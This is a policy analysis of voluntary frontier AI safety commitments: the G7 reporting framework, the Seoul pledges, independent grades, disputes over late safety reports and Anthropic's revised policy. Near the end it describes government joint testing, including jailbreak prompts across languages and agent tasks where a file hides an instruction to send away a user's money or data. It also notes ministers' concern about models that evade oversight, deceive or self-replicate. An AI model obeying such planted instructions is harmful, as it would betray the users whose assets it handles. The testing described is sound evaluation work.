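The day after the update, G7 ministers wrote of "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. At that point the broader engagement consisted mostly of declarations of intent. The number of participants had grown by only five in almost a year. The answers published in October came from 31 organisations, a little over half of the 57 that had said they would join. Some of the others may need more time.

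The growth was also uneven. The Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that seven Japanese companies answered in both the first round and the 2.0 round, so the increase of 12 came from elsewhere. The total number of respondents is a poor measure of success for frontier models, because only a few companies train them. A software firm that builds on someone else's model can submit an excellent report that adds nothing to public knowledge of how that model was tested, while the absence of a single frontier developer would leave a large gap. A form short enough for small companies may also be too short for frontier developers, whose tests matter most.

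### What a published answer can hide

Two hypothetical developers could answer the question about testing in different levels of detail. The first writes that internal and external experts tested its models for serious risks before release. The second writes that two outside firms spent three weeks with a version of its latest model with most refusals removed, that they gave it 200 practical virology problems, and that it scored below the level at which the company had promised extra safeguards.

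Both answers could be honest. A reader of the first learns that outsiders took part, but not who they were, how long they had or what they found. The second covers method, access and result, so another evaluator could ask sensible questions, such as whether three weeks was enough for serious elicitation. A form with only a box marked "external red-teaming" would hide this difference, because both companies would tick it.

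OpenAI could truthfully report that METR, an independent organisation, had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. To understand the test, a reader would also need METR's three scores, the reason they differed so widely and the terms of METR's access. An answer about a company's usual practices would not normally include these details.

Some secrecy is justified, for example about the virology questions or the details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards. But a developer could publish how many days the testers had, and whether they had access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, without helping an attacker much.

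### Good prose and comparable answers

A reporting scheme with no outside check can reward the company that writes best. The developer chooses what to describe and how, so a well-staffed policy team can make ordinary testing sound thorough, while a small laboratory with better tests and plainer prose may look worse. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2026), which helps organisations prepare a report, lists management, technical staff, and the legal and communications departments among those that need to be involved. That is sensible advice for any public document, but it means the people who ran the tests will not be the only ones deciding how to describe them.

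Imitation makes the reports harder to interpret. The Japanese ministry's guide collects common features and best practices from the first round of answers as a reference for newcomers. After reading it, a company that had never thought of hiring outside testers might hire some, or it might learn only which phrases a good report contains. Its published answers could look much the same in either case.

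Defenders of the framework can reply that it was never meant to certify anyone. *AIガバナンスに資する透明性レポートハンドブック* (江間, 工藤 and 実積, 2025), the Japanese edition of the handbook, describes its worksheets as a starting point for examining one's own organisation and talking to the people affected, not as a manual for building a perfect system. Filling in a questionnaire can prompt this kind of examination, because someone at the company has to find out who tests the models and whether anyone recorded the results, and may discover that nobody did. For a company new to AI governance, this could be the most valuable part of the exercise. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of reports from frontier developers, because they already employ evaluation teams and outside readers want to know what those teams found.

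The better reply is that a common set of questions makes companies easier to compare. Omissions are easier to spot when every company answers the same questions than when each publishes a safety page in its own format. Multiple choice is crude, but it also makes answers easier to prove wrong. A company could say "We take external perspectives seriously" while doing almost anything, but if it ticks a box for independent testing before release and no such testing took place, a former employee or a journalist could show that the answer is false. A legislator who later wanted to make reporting compulsory would have a tried set of questions to start from, and some idea of what companies can answer without great expense.

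Some work has already begun on connecting the framework to national rules. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* summarises a year of voluntary projects by the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima process (69 plus the EU by August 2026). One project studies how the reporting framework fits with different countries' governance frameworks. Its named participants are the Japanese ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator and Fayston Preparatory School, so it is a modest effort so far.

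On balance, the reply justifies having the framework but does not answer the criticism of it. A common format is worth having even when nobody checks the answers, because it takes little effort and makes later checking easier. Whether the answers are informative about safety depends on the questions. A form could include dates, the number of days testers had and the version of the model they saw. Good writing would be much less help with these than with a question about a company's "approach". Somebody would still have to check a sample of the answers against the test records, and the G7 has not given anyone that job.

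### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework and called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more coherent (G7, 2026). They also promised to start discussions, involving the OECD and members of the International Network, "with a view to improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks".

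The ministers committed to hold discussions, with no deadline beyond the end of the French presidency at the close of the year, and did not say what would count as comparable. The comparison would also cover developers' risk assessment frameworks rather than their tests. Two developers could use the same categories of danger and the same names for their thresholds, but their scores would not be comparable if one company's testers spent an afternoon on elicitation and the other's spent a month.

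The United States took part in the meeting, and the ministers adopted the declaration as its outcome document, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). So in May the American government was willing to endorse talks about comparing risk assessments, but it proved harder to agree on an institution to carry out the work.

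### The October meeting and the high-level group

France had been seeking a stronger arrangement. In September, BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was also talking to his counterparts about an organisation to deal with AI safety. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online, and the French presidency issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models.

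The October statement, as 春夏冬 describes it from the Japanese government's provisional translation, addresses frontier models more directly than the May declaration. In May the ministers named design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse. The October statement adds unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model. Ministers discussed "appropriate" measures that providers could take at every stage of development, explicitly including before release, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. These are very close to the measures the G7 had asked developers to take three years earlier, in the first action of the Hiroshima code.

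The statement calls for a coordinated approach among G7 members to sharing information about risks and incidents. It proposes building on existing work, such as that of the International Network, the international standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. It also mentions the option of a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already deals with AI security through four separate channels, two of which belong to the finance and foreign ministries' tracks, and the group would help coordinate these channels, particularly in a serious, fast-moving incident.

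France seems to have wanted more than coordination. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe, recounts what French minister Anne Le Hénanff told her country's Senate. She had sought commitments to a group that would itself test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States preferred its own approach, would not join the other six countries in a joint statement, and asked them to wait for the results of its assessment. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

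It therefore matters that the October text is only a chair's statement, like the one from Bletchley's second day. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that ministers had agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Given Le Hénanff's testimony, that is best taken as an idea under discussion that the seven governments have not all committed to pursue. She said France would return to the talks in December.

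The American objection has some merit. A group that tests models would need staff, secure computers and access to the models, and developers in the United States would have to supply much of that access. The phrase "testing advanced models" leaves at least as many of the eight questions unanswered as the declarations do. The objection is weaker against the other half of the French proposal, because governments could agree on a common form for reporting an incident, and on whom to call, without building a laboratory or settling on a test method.

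All seven foreign ministers issued a joint declaration after meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. According to the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*, it covered advanced AI models and warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime. The seven governments found it easier to agree on the danger than on a body to measure it. The text that other governments and companies signed in Paris that week promised a shared repository of findings, separate from the G7's reporting framework.

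### The example developer and the Hiroshima code

The example developer falls short of the code in several ways. It ran one automated test, where the code describes a combination of methods. No outsiders took part. All the testing happened on a single day, although developers are supposed to test at several points in a system's life. Its one-sentence announcement contains no results or description of the model's capabilities or limitations. The developer's defence under the Bletchley declaration was that "appropriate" is vague, but that defence largely fails here because the code describes what appropriate measures include.

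The company can still say that it never agreed to follow the code, and nobody can penalise it for that. To get credit for taking part, it could answer the questionnaire and truthfully write that it tests its models for weapons-related risks before release. A direct question about outside testers would be more awkward. The company could answer no, which journalists and customers could compare with its competitors' answers. It could leave the question blank and hope nobody noticed. Or it could falsely say yes, and the G7's scheme would depend on someone outside the company finding that out.

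## The Seoul commitments made by AI companies

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies made these commitments themselves, whereas governments had made the promises at Bletchley and written the Hiroshima code. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Four major developers had agreed earlier, around the Bletchley summit, to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the British testing institute that access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

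The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government last added names to the official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the 20 signatories.

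### The eight paragraphs

The text has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models (I–V), be accountable for doing so (VI) and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders (VII–VIII). The table below follows the copy in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
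|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, taking account of its capabilities, its context and its safeguards | Whether to assess before and during training ("as appropriate"); whether to consider evaluation results, including those of outsiders ("as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain them with examples, and check how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie; whether its home government has a say in them ("as appropriate") |
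| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot bring the risk back down | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to take account of new standards and best practice | How much to invest |
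| VI | To keep to I–V and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | What is sufficient |
| VII | To publish how it carries out I–VI, and to share more with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold; whether to share the rest confidentially ("as appropriate") |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models, its framework and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part |

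Three of the four uses of "as appropriate" concern outsiders: their test results, government input on the thresholds, and access to confidential details. The companies therefore kept most of their explicit discretion where outsiders might check their work.

An unnumbered passage before paragraph I is firmer. It commits the companies to "current best practices", including external red-teaming for severe threats and public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations, without the qualifier "as appropriate". A company that never used outside testers could argue that it had complied with paragraph I, but it would have difficulty arguing that it had complied with this passage.

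Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise in the texts covered so far. It passes the strict test in *Silent Revision* because the companies are the subject of the sentence and the verb is "commit". However, the promise can stop a release only after the company sets a threshold, finds that its model has reached it, and concludes that no safeguard is sufficient. The text requires only that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and does not specify who would assess this. The next day, governments announced that they would also work on proposals for thresholds.

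Under paragraph VII, a developer may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the damage from disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The developer makes that comparison itself, although it has an interest in the result.

### Companies set their own standard

Each signatory writes its own standard in a safety framework, and outsiders can then judge its conduct by that document. The Seoul text sets the topics and each company decides what to promise on them, so two signatories can promise very different things. For example, Anthropic's framework differs greatly from that of Magic, which makes coding models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve frameworks.

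| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a stated capability level | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; autonomous replication; potentially biological weapons |
| Timing | A risk report every three to six months, plus a discussion whenever it releases a significantly more capable model | Detailed tests to be ready before it deploys frontier coding models |
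| Outsiders | External evaluations "as appropriate"; a published outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Input from "relevant experts" on the design of the tests |

Before deploying a model, Magic has to test whether the model can break into computer networks, because cyberattacks are among the main threats in its policy. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy deals specifically with cyberattacks. Anthropic may well test for this ability anyway, but a high score would not in itself cross a threshold.

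Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds or evaluation schedule in it.

A company with a detailed standard has more opportunities to break it. A developer with no evaluation schedule, for example, would have no missed deadlines to report. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, which are still listed on its policy page. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed elicitation produces worse tests. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided to extend the deadline it had missed.

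California's SB 53 has since given these documents some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Legal force makes the promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less.

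### How many companies published a framework

Eleven of the 20 signatories had a published framework around the time of the Paris summit, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents. xAI's was still a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither among the eleven. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing similar.

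NVIDIA followed later, bringing the total to twelve by December 2025. The total has probably changed little since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have an unpublished framework, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

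These are the clearest breaches of the Seoul commitments, since the promise came with a fixed date and no "as appropriate".

Not every published framework covers everything the companies promised. Of the twelve, METR found capability thresholds in nine, a schedule for evaluations in nine, a commitment to full elicitation in seven, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's has neither kind of halting condition. A framework without capability thresholds may still comply, because companies may also base thresholds on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on how people will use the model. A framework without any halting condition seems harder to reconcile with paragraph IV, which requires companies to set out their process for a model that exceeds a threshold.

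### Independent grades

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit focused on AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published a score, their reasoning and the relevant quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so others can check their judgements.

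The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers outside the familiar categories, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development, so the documents that were supposed to make the Seoul text specific repeat its vagueness.

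The scores compare AI companies with industries that have managed catastrophic risks for decades, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company has broken 82 per cent of its promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies. The gap was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against a median of 20, where measures such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor require no new science.

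The study graded only what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tried to grade practice as well. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from the five companies that responded. The "risk assessment" domain covers tests that companies have carried out, rather than tests they have promised.

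| Company | Seoul signatory | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of these grades. Mistral signed them but ranked last overall, behind two companies that did not sign. Z.ai has not published its framework but received a D- for it, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations the company operates under.

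The grades are also less objective than they appear. Each panel member chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A and F. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice. Still, the two projects both ranked Anthropic first despite using different methods. Both also found that thresholds are often not measurable and that independent checks are weak or missing, and those findings matter more than the exact grades.

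### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing any safety results. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter.

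| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes the model available to the public |
| 3 April | Its head of product for Gemini explains that the release is "experimental" and that a model card (a summary of tests and design) will come later |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention external testing |
| 28 April | A 17-page update gives results for specific dangers and mentions outside testers without naming them |
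| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the letter, and Google's list of outside testers appears in the press |

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google also listed Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. It said it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

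PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII.

Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment. Google said that it had tested the model internally before release, and a late report does not disprove this. Google sent the model to the British institute after the initial release, so the institute could not influence that release. But the paragraph leaves the use of external evaluations up to the company, and the institute is not part of Google's "home government", which the text defines by where a company has its headquarters. PauseAI was right to claim only that Google had breached the spirit of this commitment.

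Google has a better case on paragraph VIII, because the paragraph sets no deadline and does not clearly require an explanation for each model. Google did not say publicly for five months whether the British institute had tested the model, even though Fortune had asked directly, but it could argue that it met the commitment in August. That defence is weak, because it would allow a company to explain nothing until it faced enough complaints.

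The text is partly to blame because it requires companies to report a model's capabilities publicly but sets no date and does not define deployment. Google could therefore call a model "experimental" while offering it to hundreds of millions of people. The letter asked Google to treat deployment as the moment the public gets access, to publish evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. A fixed deadline soon after release, such as one month, would also address much of the complaint without rushing testers.

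Other signatories also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on a tool called Deep Research 22 days after release, which is as long as Google took to publish its first model card. When the letter appeared, xAI had still not released a safety report on Grok 4, a model from July. OpenAI also declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" since other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text partly supports OpenAI's position, because it defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The commitments therefore do not cover a very capable model if a better one already exists.

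### Rewriting the frameworks

Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions up to 3.4, from July 2026. Some changes are minor, but others affect what the company has promised to do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. When a company keeps no log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision weakens a commitment or corrects an error.

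The best-known change is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The 2023 version, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts the strictest requirements in the recommendations. The company wrote, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

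Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic develops or is about to develop such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when pausing would require the greatest sacrifice.

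Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, American federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, the company believed that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) "currently not possible".

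In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Critics replied that a promise means little if it lapses when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be trusted. The Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse the change. Its index also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

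Another problem with Anthropic's argument about competitors is that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also made the promise in paragraph IV. A joint promise is a standard way to stop companies from waiting for each other to act. By requiring separate evidence that competitors are being careful, Anthropic gives their Seoul signatures very little weight. It may be right to, given the record so far, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. But if every signatory reasons this way, the joint promise won't stop them from waiting for each other.

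### Does the Seoul text allow the change?

The commitments allow this procedure, since companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as the science develops, as long as the companies explain the changes publicly. Anthropic published its reasons, a list of changes and the earlier versions, which is more than the text requires.

Whether the new content is allowed depends partly on how one reads the parenthesis in the text, which permits companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes. Read literally, this could mean that the paragraphs themselves describe approaches, so a company may replace even the promise in paragraph IV if it still manages risks effectively another way. On a narrower reading, a company may change how it carries out the eight paragraphs but not the paragraphs themselves. The narrower reading makes more sense, because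 the literal one would let a signatory abandon every specific commitment by publishing an update.

Anthropic could also rely on its freedom to set thresholds. The text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors", which might include the danger that competitors' models would pose anyway. A company could then call a risk intolerable only if its own model added substantially to the total. Version 3.0 allows this kind of reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If the analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. But Anthropic also promises in the policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, and paragraph IV has no exception for such a model because others are equally dangerous.

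On balance, version 3.0 does not fit paragraph IV well. That paragraph requires a process under which the company continues only if it judges the remaining risk to be below its thresholds, and Anthropic has replaced that with a promise that depends on its competitors. But Anthropic has not withdrawn its signature, so the Seoul pledge still applies alongside the new policy. The company would clearly break the pledge only by going ahead with a model whose risks it considered intolerable and could not reduce. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which was never in doubt and does not commit it to pausing.

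### The example developer signs up

If the example developer had signed in Seoul and then behaved as before, running one automated test the day before release and giving the public a single sentence, it would have broken several commitments. It would have no published framework and no thresholds. It would also have used no outside testers, although the passage on best practices requires them, and it would not have explained their absence, as it should under paragraph VIII. This is the first text under which the company itself would be in breach, because the company made the promises.

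The company could fix most of this in an afternoon by publishing a four-page framework in which a risk becomes intolerable only if a model can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pandemic virus. The framework could make the company's knowledge test the measure and have its chief executive judge the result. The company could also state that it consults outsiders "as appropriate" and did not consider it appropriate this time. It could then run the same test on the same day as before and truthfully announce that the model had stayed below the threshold in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues would presumably give the document a very low score. Critics could still fault the company for the lack of external red-teaming, but otherwise they would have to argue that the framework is too weak, since the company would be following it.

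## The Seoul commitments made by governments, and joint testing

On 21 May 2024, the day the companies made their pledges in Seoul, a group of leaders agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to build a network of government testing institutes. The next day a larger group, made up of ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, agreed a statement promising to work on thresholds for severe risk. The network has since run three joint testing exercises and published guidance on evaluation. Work on the thresholds has made much less progress, for reasons that the exercises help explain.

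### The ministers' statement

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), governments recognise that they have an "increasing role" in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries, if those models could pose severe risks. The words "increasing role" had appeared at Bletchley only in the chair's account of the discussion, but in Seoul 27 governments and the EU adopted them as their own position. Each government can still choose how to promote evaluations, so it could claim to be doing so whether it funded a testing institute or only wrote letters encouraging developers. The ministers also did not explain what makes an evaluation credible.

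The ministers were more specific about what a dangerous model could do. It could help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The help has to be "meaningful", and testing that properly would take an uplift study. A dangerous model could also have the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by getting round safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or replicating without explicit human approval. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, although the G7's Hiroshima code had listed offensive cyber operations seven months earlier.

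The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could meet this commitment by taking part in discussions that produced a proposal, even if no one adopted it.

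As at Bletchley, the British government described the result in stronger terms than the text supports. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers do not call the thresholds shared. Some press coverage went further, such as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

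The ministers attached no consequence to crossing their thresholds, so these would not have been red lines in the usual sense of points that nobody may cross. Under the companies' pledges, by contrast, a developer has to stop if it cannot bring a risk back below its threshold. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, made the same distinction in the press release, saying that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe.

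China sent representatives to the ministers' session, but MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, noted that it was not part of the agreements.

### The missing thresholds

The governments' later technical work on evaluation contains no agreed threshold. In February 2026, the network of institutes published eight points of consensus in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. None of the eight sets a level of danger. The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, it is hard to say which score would count as severe. The guidance that followed in July 2026 excludes the interpretation of results.

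In May 2026, G7 ministers promised to start discussions on comparing risk assessment frameworks, which also suggests that governments had no common thresholds. Companies have continued to set their own.

Politics may account for some of this, but there is also a technical obstacle, because a shared threshold requires a shared way of measuring. If a model scores 40 per cent on one institute's test and 60 per cent on another's, the institutes will disagree about whether it has reached an agreed threshold of 50 per cent. The leaders' statement of 21 May addressed this problem.

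### From the statement of intent to the International Network

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable, and listed steps that "may" help: sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations "where appropriate". They also expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

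These verbs are weaker than the ones the ministers used, but the network was set up. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but are not members in their own right. Kenya had signed only the ministers' text.

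In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". Two important members, the British and American institutes, had already dropped the word from their own names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively.

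The new name seems to match a change of emphasis. In 2024 the members described their purpose as understanding the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to minimise harm. By 2026 they more often wrote about trust and adoption, and British minister Kanishka Narayan explained the Network's work almost entirely in those terms. A good method for measuring ability is useful for both purposes, but an organisation that wants to help businesses adopt AI may start with different tests from one that worries about biological weapons.

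### The first two exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | A trial of testing methods |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 699 English prompts, with translations into nine languages |
| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
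| Third, July 2025: cybersecurity | UK | Two open models, both unnamed | 119 hacking tasks |

The pilot was a proof of concept for the San Francisco meeting. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, it was meant to begin clarifying how countries can test together. The United States helped lead the pilot but does not appear among the participants in either of the later exercises, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

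The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

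Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property.

In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions after a warning. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided refusing directly, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A grader that looked for a blunt "no" could therefore count the warnings as refusals and miss the indirect refusals.

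The translations also affected the test. A Telugu prompt that keeps its English names is not fully translated, and a reference to a Japanese celebrity may mean little elsewhere. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture. Adapting prompts makes a test more realistic but its results harder to compare across languages, because the questions differ.

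### Agents that fail safely

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest exercise so far.

In the half on fraud and data leaks, the agents worked with simulated tools in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. A third group involved harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password.

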